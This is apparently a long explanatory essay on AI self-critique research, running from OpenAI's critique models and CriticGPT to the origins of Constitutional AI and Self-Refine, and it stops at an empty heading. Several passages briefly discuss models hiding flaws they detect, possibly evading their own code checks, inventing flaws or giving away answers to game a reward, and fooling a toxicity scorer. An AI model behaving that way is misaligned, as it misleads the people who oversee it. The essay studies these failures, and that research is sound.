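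*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could analyse answers to maths, programming and general questions and judge each one right or wrong. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing, and judging their own answers was especially difficult. This is less encouraging than OpenAI's result, but the test was stricter. A model had to judge each answer correctly, whereas OpenAI's models only had to make one useful point about a summary that people already knew was flawed.

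In the revision experiments, the researchers let a model keep its original summary if it judged the revision more likely to be flawed. Small models gained almost nothing from revising, but large models improved their summaries with or without a critique. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, the revisions beat the original summaries only about 60% of the time.

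Writing eight critiques to choose from also takes extra computation. With roughly the same amount, a model could write eight new summaries and keep the one it judged least likely to be flawed, which worked about as well. Writing eight revisions directly, without critiques, and keeping the best appeared to work even better. Critiques were therefore not clearly worth the extra computation as a way to improve the model's own output. Anthropic's loop did not pick the best of several candidates, and its critiques made little difference for large models either.

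### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

If a model can tell that a summary is bad but can't explain why, it is little help to a human judge. Saunders and colleagues measured this problem by putting three abilities on the same scale:

- **Generation (G):** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one it scores as less likely to have a flaw.
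- **Critique (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious critique.

The score is how often the kept answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, so G is 50% by definition. Hypothetically, if D were 60% and C were 56%, the gap between discrimination and critique would be 4 points. This would mean that the model's yes-or-no scores contain information about quality that its critiques don't convey to people.

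Even a perfect choice between two answers scores only 75%. Suppose the opponent is one of the same two answers, picked at random. Half the time it is the worse one, and the chosen answer wins. The other half it is the chosen answer itself, which counts as a tie, or half a win:

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

With N answers, the opponent is the best one with probability 1/N, so the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N). (Against a new, third answer, a perfect choice would win only two-thirds of the time, because the third answer would be the best of the three in one case out of three.)

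On summaries, models were better at discrimination than at critique, by about the same amount at every model size. OpenAI took this as a sign that models know about problems "that they can't or don't articulate", and called closing the gap a priority for its alignment research. A model that hid its mistakes would produce such a gap, but the gap could also have more innocent causes. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries tend to have flaws, and mark a summary down without noticing any flaw in it.

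The gap also depended on the task. It was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques did better than the yes-or-no scores. Part of the reason is that a person checks whether each critique is valid for summaries, and a program does so for the artificial tasks. The model can therefore benefit from a lucky guess at a flaw, while its yes-or-no score gets no such check.

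In another test, relevant to debate, the researchers replaced the human check with the model's own rating of its critiques, and used this rating to choose between an honest summary and a misleading one. Accuracy rose as the model wrote more critiques, but appeared to level off below the accuracy of the simple yes-or-no score. A basic form of debate might therefore have worked worse on this task than ordinary training on human judgements.

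### CriticGPT

OpenAI returned to the idea with a stronger model and a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They name the 2022 study as their closest predecessor, but they trained their critic with RLHF, whereas the earlier one learned to imitate human critiques.

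Contractors might not know whether a critique of complicated code was right. So in most cases, a contractor first inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, described it as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug the critiques should mention. These rankings trained the reward model for RLHF. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

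CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT's performance with a larger model and no special training would take about 30 times the computation in pretraining. The results on mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally are harder to interpret because OpenAI's two accounts differ. Evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but the comparison is with human critiques in the paper's abstract and with ChatGPT's critiques in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

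The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is the reward model's score and h is the number of passages the critique highlights. A higher λ produces longer critiques that miss less but raise more false alarms. A contractor working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than one working alone and invented fewer bugs than the model did, though more than an unaided person.

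The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

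McAleese and colleagues distinguish this line of work from self-correction because it is meant to improve a person's judgement, not the model's answer. They cite Constitutional AI as one example of self-correction. They did not test whether RLHF with a critic's help produces a better model, a test that would have been expensive. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

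### A code reviewer in daily use

By late 2025 OpenAI was using a successor to CriticGPT. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer. OpenAI uses the new reviewer on every proposed change to its own code, and in October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

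The team accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighs the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. At OpenAI, 52.7% of the comments lead the author to change the code.

The reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing system use the same underlying model, so reviewing AI-written code is a form of self-critique. Programmers act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by that system and 53% of its comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues think these rates are close enough to suggest that the model is not learning to evade its own checks, but acknowledge that they cannot measure this directly. They also worry that programmers will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

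In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz presents the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. These claims can both be true if "protocol" means a full procedure such as debate. OpenAI's reviewer helps people supervise AI-written code, but *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* does not describe training the next model on people's assisted judgements, as recursive reward modelling would.

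### Training critics on the revisions they produce

Most research on trained critics in 2025 and 2026 aims to help another model revise its work, so researchers can easily score a critique by measuring whether the answer improved. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming problems this way. The critic writes several critiques of a program, a second model with fixed parameters revises the program after each one, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revision passes the tests. After training, the critic works without test results.

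The table shows results on a set of difficult programming problems, as percentages of all the problems. The "fixed" column gives the programs that revision changed from wrong to right, and the "broken" column gives those it changed from right to wrong.

| Critique | Fixed | Broken | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Self-critique without training | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Critic after finetuning on example critiques | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
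| Critic after reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 |

Before finetuning, the model's self-critiques fixed some programs but broke almost as many. Finetuning increased both numbers but left the total number of working programs unchanged. Reinforcement learning helped, partly by teaching the critic to leave working programs alone.

For tasks without tests, a judge model can compare the answers. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic based on how often a judge preferred the revised answers to the originals. A 7-billion-parameter critic's average on this score rose from 70.8 to 81.1 across five kinds of task, including dialogue and summaries. When the researchers instead trained the critic on a judge's opinion of which critique was better, it reached only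 72.3, so the critiques a judge prefers apparently don't always help a model revise.

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter critic trained on task outcomes raised another model's success rate on a question-answering test by 25.31 percentage points. But on problems that a model can solve in one pass, rewarding the critic for the result can teach it to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. The critic then earns a high reward without explaining what was wrong with the first answer. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics trained to give only high-level advice, whose advice raised the success rates of six programming agents by 5.6% to 16.0%.

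*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) addresses the same difficulty through the critic's reward. A critique earns credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the model revising the answer acts on it, and the answer improves in that respect. Training alternates between the two models so that the critic's advice stays within what the other model can carry out.

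### Critics that invent flaws

CriticGPT's false alarms have a counterpart in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the reward depended only on matching an expert's score, the verifier could invent a flaw and still earn full marks. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. This is close to the 2022 task of judging whether a critique is helpful. The verifier's reward became

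R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

so a correct score supported by an invented flaw earns nothing if the second checker gives the analysis a zero. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. The second checker measured that improvement itself, though, and may have been lenient towards a verifier trained to satisfy it.

The model that wrote the proofs had a related fault. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues made the proof worth 76% of the reward and an accurate self-assessment 24%. A worthless proof could then still earn up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identified its flaws, but nothing if the self-assessment rated it perfect.

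After training, the model usually identified the real problems in the proofs it failed to complete. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with many rounds of checking and revision. This is direct evidence that training can make a model state flaws it would otherwise pass over, at least in proofs, where experts can agree on what counts as an error.

Human critiques are still useful in this work. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts criteria from them and applies the criteria to examples that record only which answer was better. The criteria help train a reward model that writes critiques, so each human critique contributes to more than one example.

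### A weaker model as the critic

Scalable oversight is meant for cases where the judge is less capable than the model it supervises. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of a 14-billion-parameter one. On an instruction-following test, the larger model got 61.6% right at the first attempt and 72.1% after revising with the smaller model's critiques. On difficult science questions the gain was much smaller, from 50.5% to 52.0%.

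The researchers also reused selected critiques, including some that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On the science questions, the model scored 83.8% with no critique, 83.3% with these bad critiques and 92.4% with good ones. On the instructions test, however, bad critiques raised the score from 77.8% to 88.0%, close to the 90.9% it reached with good ones.

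Much of the gain on that test may therefore have come from a second try at the answer. Jin and colleagues did not include direct revision, which would have separated the effect of the critique from that of the second try. Their training method also requires someone to know the correct answer, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct.

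## What the Constitutional AI stage took from earlier work

Anthropic's critique-and-revision stage has a lot in common with OpenAI's self-critiquing models and with the first paper from Scheurer's group, but it is hard to establish whether Anthropic's researchers borrowed from either. The evidence consists of citations, some people's ties to more than one project, and recollections by Anthropic's founders, who mostly describe the other stage of the method.

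### What the citations acknowledge

Bai and colleagues cite work by Zhao, Scheurer and Saunders on self-critique and feedback in ordinary language. They call these methods "very similar to our supervised constitutional step", meaning the critique-and-revision stage. They also list two papers from October 2022 as recent work on self-supervision, in which a model helps produce its own training signal. These are Huang and colleagues' paper on majority-vote training and a chatbot study by Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*.

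The phrase "very similar" doesn't show whether Bai and colleagues borrowed the method or came across the other papers while writing up their results. They are more explicit elsewhere about what they used. They describe their work as an extension of RLHF and a follow-up to Anthropic's earlier papers on assistants, and they credit Kojima and colleagues with the sentence that starts the model's reasoning in the second stage. Where they introduce the loop, they cite earlier work for the harmful prompts but not for the critique or the revision. This is only weak evidence against direct borrowing, because researchers seldom record where an idea came from.

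Bai and colleagues cite Scheurer and Saunders together in two other places, both times when suggesting work they had not done. They suggest that future systems could learn to imitate the explanations people give when judging AI behaviour, and that a few excellent human demonstrations could improve the model's reasoning. In these passages, the two papers are examples of learning from human-written feedback, which the critique-and-revision stage mostly avoids.

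The Constitutional AI paper doesn't cite STaR, but that is only weak evidence that the team didn't know of it. The reference list has only 26 entries, five of them Anthropic's own papers, and it also omits PEER, Re3 and Self-Correction, three 2022 systems that revise text. Huang and colleagues compare their results with STaR's, so anyone at Anthropic who read their paper closely would have come across STaR.

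### Why *Ethical-Advice Taker* is an odd match

Zhao and colleagues gave written advice to a model before it answered and never asked it to criticise or rewrite anything, so their method doesn't fit Bai and colleagues' description of it.

Both projects use written principles. Zhao and colleagues sorted their questions into six themes, such as poverty and criminality, and wrote advice for each. Some of Anthropic's principles likewise deal with a single kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues also recommended that ethics experts design and approve such advice, and Bai and colleagues thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop Anthropic's principles. *Ethical-Advice Taker* is therefore a better precedent for the constitution than for the critique-and-revision loop.

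Another Anthropic project may explain the citation. The company's study of moral self-correction, published two months after *Constitutional AI*, compares its results with those in Zhao and colleagues' 2021 paper. People at Anthropic were probably reading that paper for the study around the time Bai and Kaplan were drafting *Constitutional AI*.

### Complaints from chatbot users

The study by Shi and colleagues at Meta AI and Columbia University is closer to Anthropic's loop than the label "self-supervision" suggests. The researchers wanted a chatbot to learn from its mistakes after release. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 rated its messages only 5% to 6% of the time, but people often say what is wrong in the conversation itself. For example, if they are talking about fruit and the chatbot changes the subject, the user may object and ask to go back to fruit.

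Their method, JUICER, has four steps:

1. The researchers train one model to judge whether a user was satisfied with a reply, and another, the corrector, to rewrite bad replies using the user's complaint.
2. The first model labels the replies that users did not rate.
3. The corrector writes 60 new versions of each bad reply. The program keeps the one that the first model rates highest, or drops the example if that model rejects them all.
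4. The researchers retrain the chatbot with the corrected replies added to its training data.

The complaints helped both the first model and the corrector. The first model was about 75% accurate when it saw only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% when it also saw the user's next message. The corrector wrote better replies when it could read the complaint. But some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", are of little use to the corrector because they show that a reply failed but not how to fix it, so Shi and colleagues also tested a filter to pick out complaints that a model could act on.

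Adding the corrected replies improved the chatbot more than training only on corrections written by people. Shi and colleagues' method uses written feedback to revise replies and then finetunes on the revisions, as does the method of Scheurer and colleagues, which they adapted as a baseline. Their method fits the phrase "very similar" much better than *Ethical-Advice Taker* does, so the way Bai and colleagues group their citations is a poor guide to which works influenced them. Shi and colleagues' paper is unlikely to have inspired the stage, because it came out only two months before *Constitutional AI*, when Anthropic had probably completed much of its work.

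### Which steps had precedents

In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human judgements of whether it had broken particular rules. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that these rules have something in common with their principles. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a certain prompt were always in its input.

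In the table, "no human labels" means that nobody judges, corrects or supplies answers for the quality that the training is meant to improve.

| Work | Feedback in words | Written by the model itself | Stated principles | Revision | Finetuning on revisions | No human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Askell and colleagues, context distillation | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
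| Chain-of-thought prompting | No | No | No | No | No | No training |
| STaR | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saunders and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Sparrow | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

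The entry for Saunders and colleagues is "partly" because they trained their model on revisions written by people but not on its own revisions. For Constitutional AI, the last column applies only to harmlessness, because the model that wrote the critiques had already learned from human comparisons of helpfulness.

Every step had a precedent, but none of the earlier works in the table combined them all. One could build Anthropic's stage from Scheurer's procedure by replacing the human comments with critiques from a model like OpenAI's and using written principles to specify what the model should criticise. Saunders and colleagues had already suggested the repeated rounds of revision as future work.

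The combination made it practical to produce far more training data, because Anthropic could reuse its principles on every draft, while Scheurer's method needed a new human comment for each one.

A new combination of known steps could be a sign of borrowing, but Anthropic may also have arrived at it by working on the problem. The company wanted to train a harmless assistant without labels for harm, and it already had a model that followed instructions. Telling that model to find and remove the harm in an answer is a fairly obvious thing to try.

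### People with ties to several projects

Ethan Perez is the clearest link between the projects, because he co-wrote both Scheurer's paper and *Constitutional AI*. Kyunghyun Cho also co-wrote Scheurer's paper. According to FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez*, Perez completed a doctorate in language processing at New York University, where Cho was one of his advisers.

Acknowledgements show that these groups were in contact by April 2022. That month, when Scheurer's paper also came out, Anthropic published its main paper on RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It thanks Perez, Sam Bowman, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Jeff Wu for comments on a draft. Leike and Wu also co-wrote OpenAI's critique paper. In June, Saunders and colleagues thanked Christiano, Perez, Scheurer and two more of Scheurer's co-authors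 for discussions about their project. By September, Perez was one of the Anthropic authors on *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022).

At least one *Constitutional AI* author therefore knew Scheurer's method firsthand and had discussed OpenAI's method with the people developing it. Another author, Bowman, had advised Scheurer's group.

Anthropic therefore had access to the ideas, but Perez does not appear to have led the project. Bai and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, with developing the main ideas in discussion with Bai, Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Kaplan carried out some of the initial experiments, which Askell helped develop, and Bai then developed the method further and ran most of the paper's experiments. Perez worked on the evaluation framework. He and Bowman are also among eleven colleagues credited for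 conversations in which the ideas developed. These credits cover both stages together, so they don't show who first proposed critique and revision.

### The case for oversight research

Bai and colleagues list using AI to help supervise other AI as their first motivation, and they cite debate and iterated amplification as earlier proposals for doing this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-authored both proposals and *Constitutional AI*. Christiano, who also co-authored both proposals, is the first person thanked in *Constitutional AI*, for discussions. In a 2023 interview, *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei said that the best solutions to many safety problems almost always involve AI itself.

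Given these links, oversight research is a convincing source for Anthropic's aim, but a less convincing one for its procedure. Debate and OpenAI's critics are meant to help a person judge, whereas in Anthropic's loop the model acts on a critique that no one has checked. Bai and colleagues write that they want to make human supervision more effective in the long run, but in their experiment they deliberately reduce it as far as they can.

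Among oversight research, the procedure most resembles OpenAI's revision experiments, in which a model also criticised and then rewrote its own answers. But Saunders and colleagues treated revision as a secondary use of critiques and left open how best to use their revision data to improve a model.

### The case for academic language research

Scheurer's paper matches Constitutional AI more closely, because it also finetunes a model on the revisions. Bai and colleagues also take chain-of-thought reasoning from language research and treat critiques as a form of it.

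Scheurer and colleagues used language feedback to learn more from each human judgement. Anthropic used it to avoid collecting new human judgements of harm, partly so that researchers could change the training objective without asking people to label answers again. Anthropic could still have borrowed the procedure for this different purpose.

Academic language research is also hard to separate from oversight research. Scheurer's group thanked Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal, as well as Wu and Bowman, and received funding from Open Philanthropy, which supported work on AI safety. Saunders and colleagues cited Scheurer's work and wrote that research on chain of thought supported their findings on revision. By mid-2022, people at several institutions were reading and commenting on each other's work, so an idea could easily have reached Anthropic by more than one route.

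### The case for Anthropic's own work

The stage was meant to solve a problem described in Anthropic's earlier papers. Bai, Jones and colleagues had found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. They blamed it partly on their data, which taught models to avoid harmful requests but rarely showed them how to respond constructively, as a "hostage negotiator" would. Anthropic's revisions show this kind of response, such as suggesting food banks to a would-be shoplifter.

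Bai, Jones and colleagues also warned that people stop penalising a model's mistakes once they become subtle enough, and that researchers needed to start developing methods other than human feedback. But they did not propose self-critique in their discussion. One of their suggestions was that an independent organisation build a high-quality dataset of human preferences, which is nearly the opposite of removing human labels.

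Constitutional AI also drew on two other in-house projects. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had released 38,961 red-teaming attacks, and their project supplied a large share of the human-written harmful prompts. Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated. Bai and colleagues relied on this finding in the second stage, so it does little to explain the first stage.

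Context distillation is a closer precedent for the finetuning step. Two of the researchers wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, consisting of 14 made-up conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With this prompt in its input, a large model chose better answers. Askell and colleagues then trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt. If Z is the prompt, X is a text, p is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, they minimised

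KL( p(X | Z) ‖ p_θ(X) ) = E[ log p(X | Z) ] − E[ log p_θ(X) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is an average over the texts the prompted model would write. Training can't change the first term on the right, so the model improves only by giving higher probability to what the prompted model would write.

Finetuning on revisions works in much the same way. Given a revision A′, training minimises −log p_θ(A′ | Q), where Q is the original question. The input leaves out the first answer, the critique and the principle. In both methods, a model writes better text with the help of extra input, and training teaches a model to do without that input. The main difference is that context distillation copies the prompted model's probabilities for each next token, in practice only those of the 50 most likely tokens, while the critique-and-revision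 stage trains on text the model has written.

Bai and colleagues do not make this connection. They mention that they had stopped using context distillation to prepare models for RLHF because reinforcement learning improved the models much more. Still, Askell, Bai and Kaplan all co-wrote the 2021 paper, so they had a way to make prompted behaviour permanent four months before Scheurer's paper appeared. They did not need to get this part of the method from Scheurer.

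### What Anthropic's founders remember

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic released, one co-founder recalls discussing Constitutional AI at the start of the company. Kaplan apparently said they would just write a constitution for a language model and that this would change all of its behaviour, which sounded "incredibly crazy" at the time. The reply seems to be Kaplan's, since a transcript with speaker labels lists it under the person who had answered to "Jared" earlier. He says he and Amodei had talked about the idea for a while. The first versions were quite complicated, and the team simplified them until the method relied largely on models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

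Anthropic started in 2021, so if these memories are accurate, the idea of a constitution is older than the papers by Scheurer and Saunders. But multiple-choice questions belong to the second stage, and nobody in this exchange mentions critique or revision. The complicated early versions might have included critique and revision, or the team might have added them later. The founders were also speaking informally, years afterwards, about one of their company's best-known ideas.

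Amodei also names no outside precedent in the Amodei and Midha interview. He describes one copy of a model doing a task while another judges whether the result follows the constitution, and presents this as an alternative to RLHF, which he had helped to invent at OpenAI. In STVP's *Constitutional AI transcript* (2024), from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, an Anthropic speaker credits the company's "brilliant research team" with the idea, but is referring to the constitution in general.

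The evidence therefore best supports Anthropic's own work as the source of the constitution, the problem of evasive answers, the harmful prompts and the practice of training on prompted behaviour. The evidence is weaker for critique and revision. Some outside influence on these steps is fairly likely through Perez, even if it only gave Kaplan's group a reason to expect that models could revise their answers usefully. But the group could also have tried critique and revision independently with a model that already followed instructions. The date of Kaplan's first critique experiments would help to settle this, because experiments before April 2022 could not have drawn on Scheurer's published paper. Bai and colleagues report that Kaplan ran some of the initial experiments, but they don't say when.

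## Self-Refine (March 2023) and the trained correctors before it

In the months before Constitutional AI, three other groups released systems that revise text a model has written. They matter mainly as background to Self-Refine, which was designed to improve answers by revising them without first training a model to do so.

### PEER: learning from Wikipedia's edits

Wikipedia stores past versions of its articles, often with a short comment from the editor explaining the change. *PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) used about five million of these edits to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The name stands for plan, edit, explain, repeat. The model writes a plan such as "fix grammar errors", edits the text to match, and can then explain the edit. It repeats this with the new text until an edit changes nothing or it reaches a preset limit.

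A plan is closer to one of Anthropic's revision requests than to a critique, because it gives an instruction without necessarily identifying a fault. Either the model or a user can write the plan. When the model was given the original editor's comment as its plan, it reproduced the editor's change exactly in 23.1% of Wikipedia tests, compared with 18.0% for a version trained and tested without plans.

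Most kinds of writing have no public edit history, so the researchers trained another model to undo edits and used it to invent earlier drafts of finished news articles and forum questions. They then trained the editing model to turn those drafts back into the finished texts. This improved its edits in all eight new subject areas they tested.

Schick and colleagues also compared PEER with much larger models on six editing tasks, using SARI, a score for how well a system chooses which words to add, delete and keep. PEER averaged 43.6 and the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT averaged 39.4, although InstructGPT did better on three of the tasks. Running PEER three times on each text instead of once improved its grammar corrections but lowered its score on removing biased wording, from 56.6 to 45.2.

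### Re3: revising long stories

GPT-3 tended to write incoherent plots in stories of 2,000 words or more. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) had it plan the setting, characters and outline first, then write the story one passage at a time with the relevant parts of the plan in its input. Revision consisted of two further steps, which the paper calls rewriting and editing.

In the rewriting step, GPT-3 writes several versions of the next passage, and two smaller trained models pick the one that best fits the story so far and the outline. This is a form of best-of-N and doesn't change the text of any version. The editing step keeps a record of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, checks each new passage against the record, and has GPT-3 correct any contradiction.

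Crowdworkers compared stories from the full system with stories from versions that each lacked one step. They judged 56.0% of the full system's stories to have a coherent plot, compared with 42.3% when Yang and colleagues removed the choice between passages. Removing the editing step, the only one that revised anything, made no significant difference (57.3% with it and 60.3% without).

Poor detection was part of the problem. In a separate test, the researchers planted contradictions about characters in some stories. Given one story with a contradiction and one without, the system would have rated the contradictory one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3 could usually fix an isolated detail, but it sometimes made unwanted changes as well.

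### Self-Correction: a separate model for revising

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, trained a second model, the corrector, to turn a poor output into a better one. Their method needs no human corrections. A generator writes many outputs for each problem, and a program scores them, for example by running code and checking its answer. The corrector then trains on pairs of outputs for the same problem, learning to turn the lower-scoring output into the higher-scoring one.

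If y is the first output and y′ the better one, the chance of choosing that pair for training is

P(y, y′) ∝ exp( α[v(y′) − v(y)] + β s(y, y′) )

where v is the score and s measures how similar the two texts are. A larger α favours big improvements, and a larger β favours small changes to the text. The corrector's own outputs join the collection as training continues, which creates new pairs. When the researchers dropped the rule that the second output must score higher, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell from 78.24% to 62.35%.

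In one problem, Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dogs, and the question is how many hours this takes over 30 days. The generator's program multiplies 20 by 2 and then by 30, and prints 1,200, the number of minutes. The corrector keeps those lines and adds one that divides by 60, giving 20 hours.

The generator and corrector had 1.3 billion parameters each. The generator alone solved 8.57% of the GSM8K maths problems, and the corrector raised this to 21.26%. When the corrector revised only answers already known to be wrong, the score reached 24.22%. The difference of about 3 points implies that the corrector made roughly a third of the initially correct answers wrong.

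In the main version of the method, a model trained specifically to correct outputs revises them directly, without writing a critique. In another experiment, Welleck and colleagues gave the corrector written feedback from GPT-3, and accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 74.31% to 81.76%. But GPT-3 had the correct solution in its prompt when it wrote the feedback, so this was a test with oracle feedback.

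The corrector also made GPT-2's text less toxic. With 25 continuations per harmless prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52% to 2.6%. The same automatic scorer supplied both the training signal and the test results, so the corrector may partly have learned to produce toxic text that the scorer fails to detect.

### One model and three prompts

A trained corrector needs fresh data, and often a new scoring program, for every task. Madaan and colleagues, whose team included Welleck, replaced the training with prompts. In Self-Refine, a single model M writes the answer, the feedback and the revision, and its parameters never change. For an input x, the steps are:

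1. Answer: y₀ = M(p_gen, x)
2. Feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)
3. Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Each p is a prompt with worked examples for that step. The comments in the feedback examples identify particular phrases to change and propose a way to improve them. The revision prompt also contains every earlier draft and comment, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until they reach a set number of rounds or the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The experiments allowed at most four rounds. The last revision is normally the final answer.

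In one example, the first draft is a correct program that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. The model's feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better. The revision replaces the loop with the formula. For N = 1,000,000, the loop performs about a million additions, while the formula only multiplies 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halves the result.

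Self-Refine needs no training data, but someone still has to write examples for each new task, and the model must already be able to follow them.

### Large gains in dialogue, almost none in maths

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and presented it at the NeurIPS 2023 conference. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score for the model's ordinary output, then the score with Self-Refine. GPT-3.5 here means text-davinci-003, and ChatGPT means gpt-3.5-turbo.

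| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 14.8 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 27.3 / 36.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, judged by GPT-4 | 37.4 / 51.3 | 27.7 / 63.1 | 27.4 / 56.2 |
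| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 64.1 / 64.1 | 74.8 / 75.0 | 92.9 / 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 given words | Words included, plus GPT-4's judgement | 16.0 / 39.7 | 2.75 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 61.3 |

Self-Refine describes GPT-4's dialogue result as an improvement of 49.2 points, from 25.4 to 74.6. But the two dialogue scores add up to 100 for every model, so they are evidently the shares of comparisons won by the first and revised replies. GPT-4's revised replies won about three times as often as its first replies. Equally good replies would each have scored 50, so 74.6 is a clear win but only 24.6 points above an even result.

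This affects the paper's headline average improvement of about 20 points, because that figure combines margins of victory with ordinary scores. On code speed and maths, the two tasks that need no judgement from a person or a model, the average improvement across the three models was 3.5 points.

GPT-4 judged the dialogue replies, including when it had written both. Madaan and colleagues compared its preferences with their own and report agreement of 82% for sentiment, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. They had judged 150 pairs of outputs for each task without knowing which method produced which output.

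| Task | Preferred Self-Refine (%) | Preferred the ordinary output (%) | No preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 75.00 | 21.43 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue | 47.58 | 19.66 | 32.76 |
| Acronyms | 44.59 | 12.16 | 43.24 |

People also favoured the revisions, though on two of the tasks they often had no preference. Counting ties as half a win, Self-Refine won 64% of the dialogue comparisons. That is near the scores GPT-4 gave the two weaker models and well below the 74.6 it gave its own revisions.

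### Why maths hardly improved

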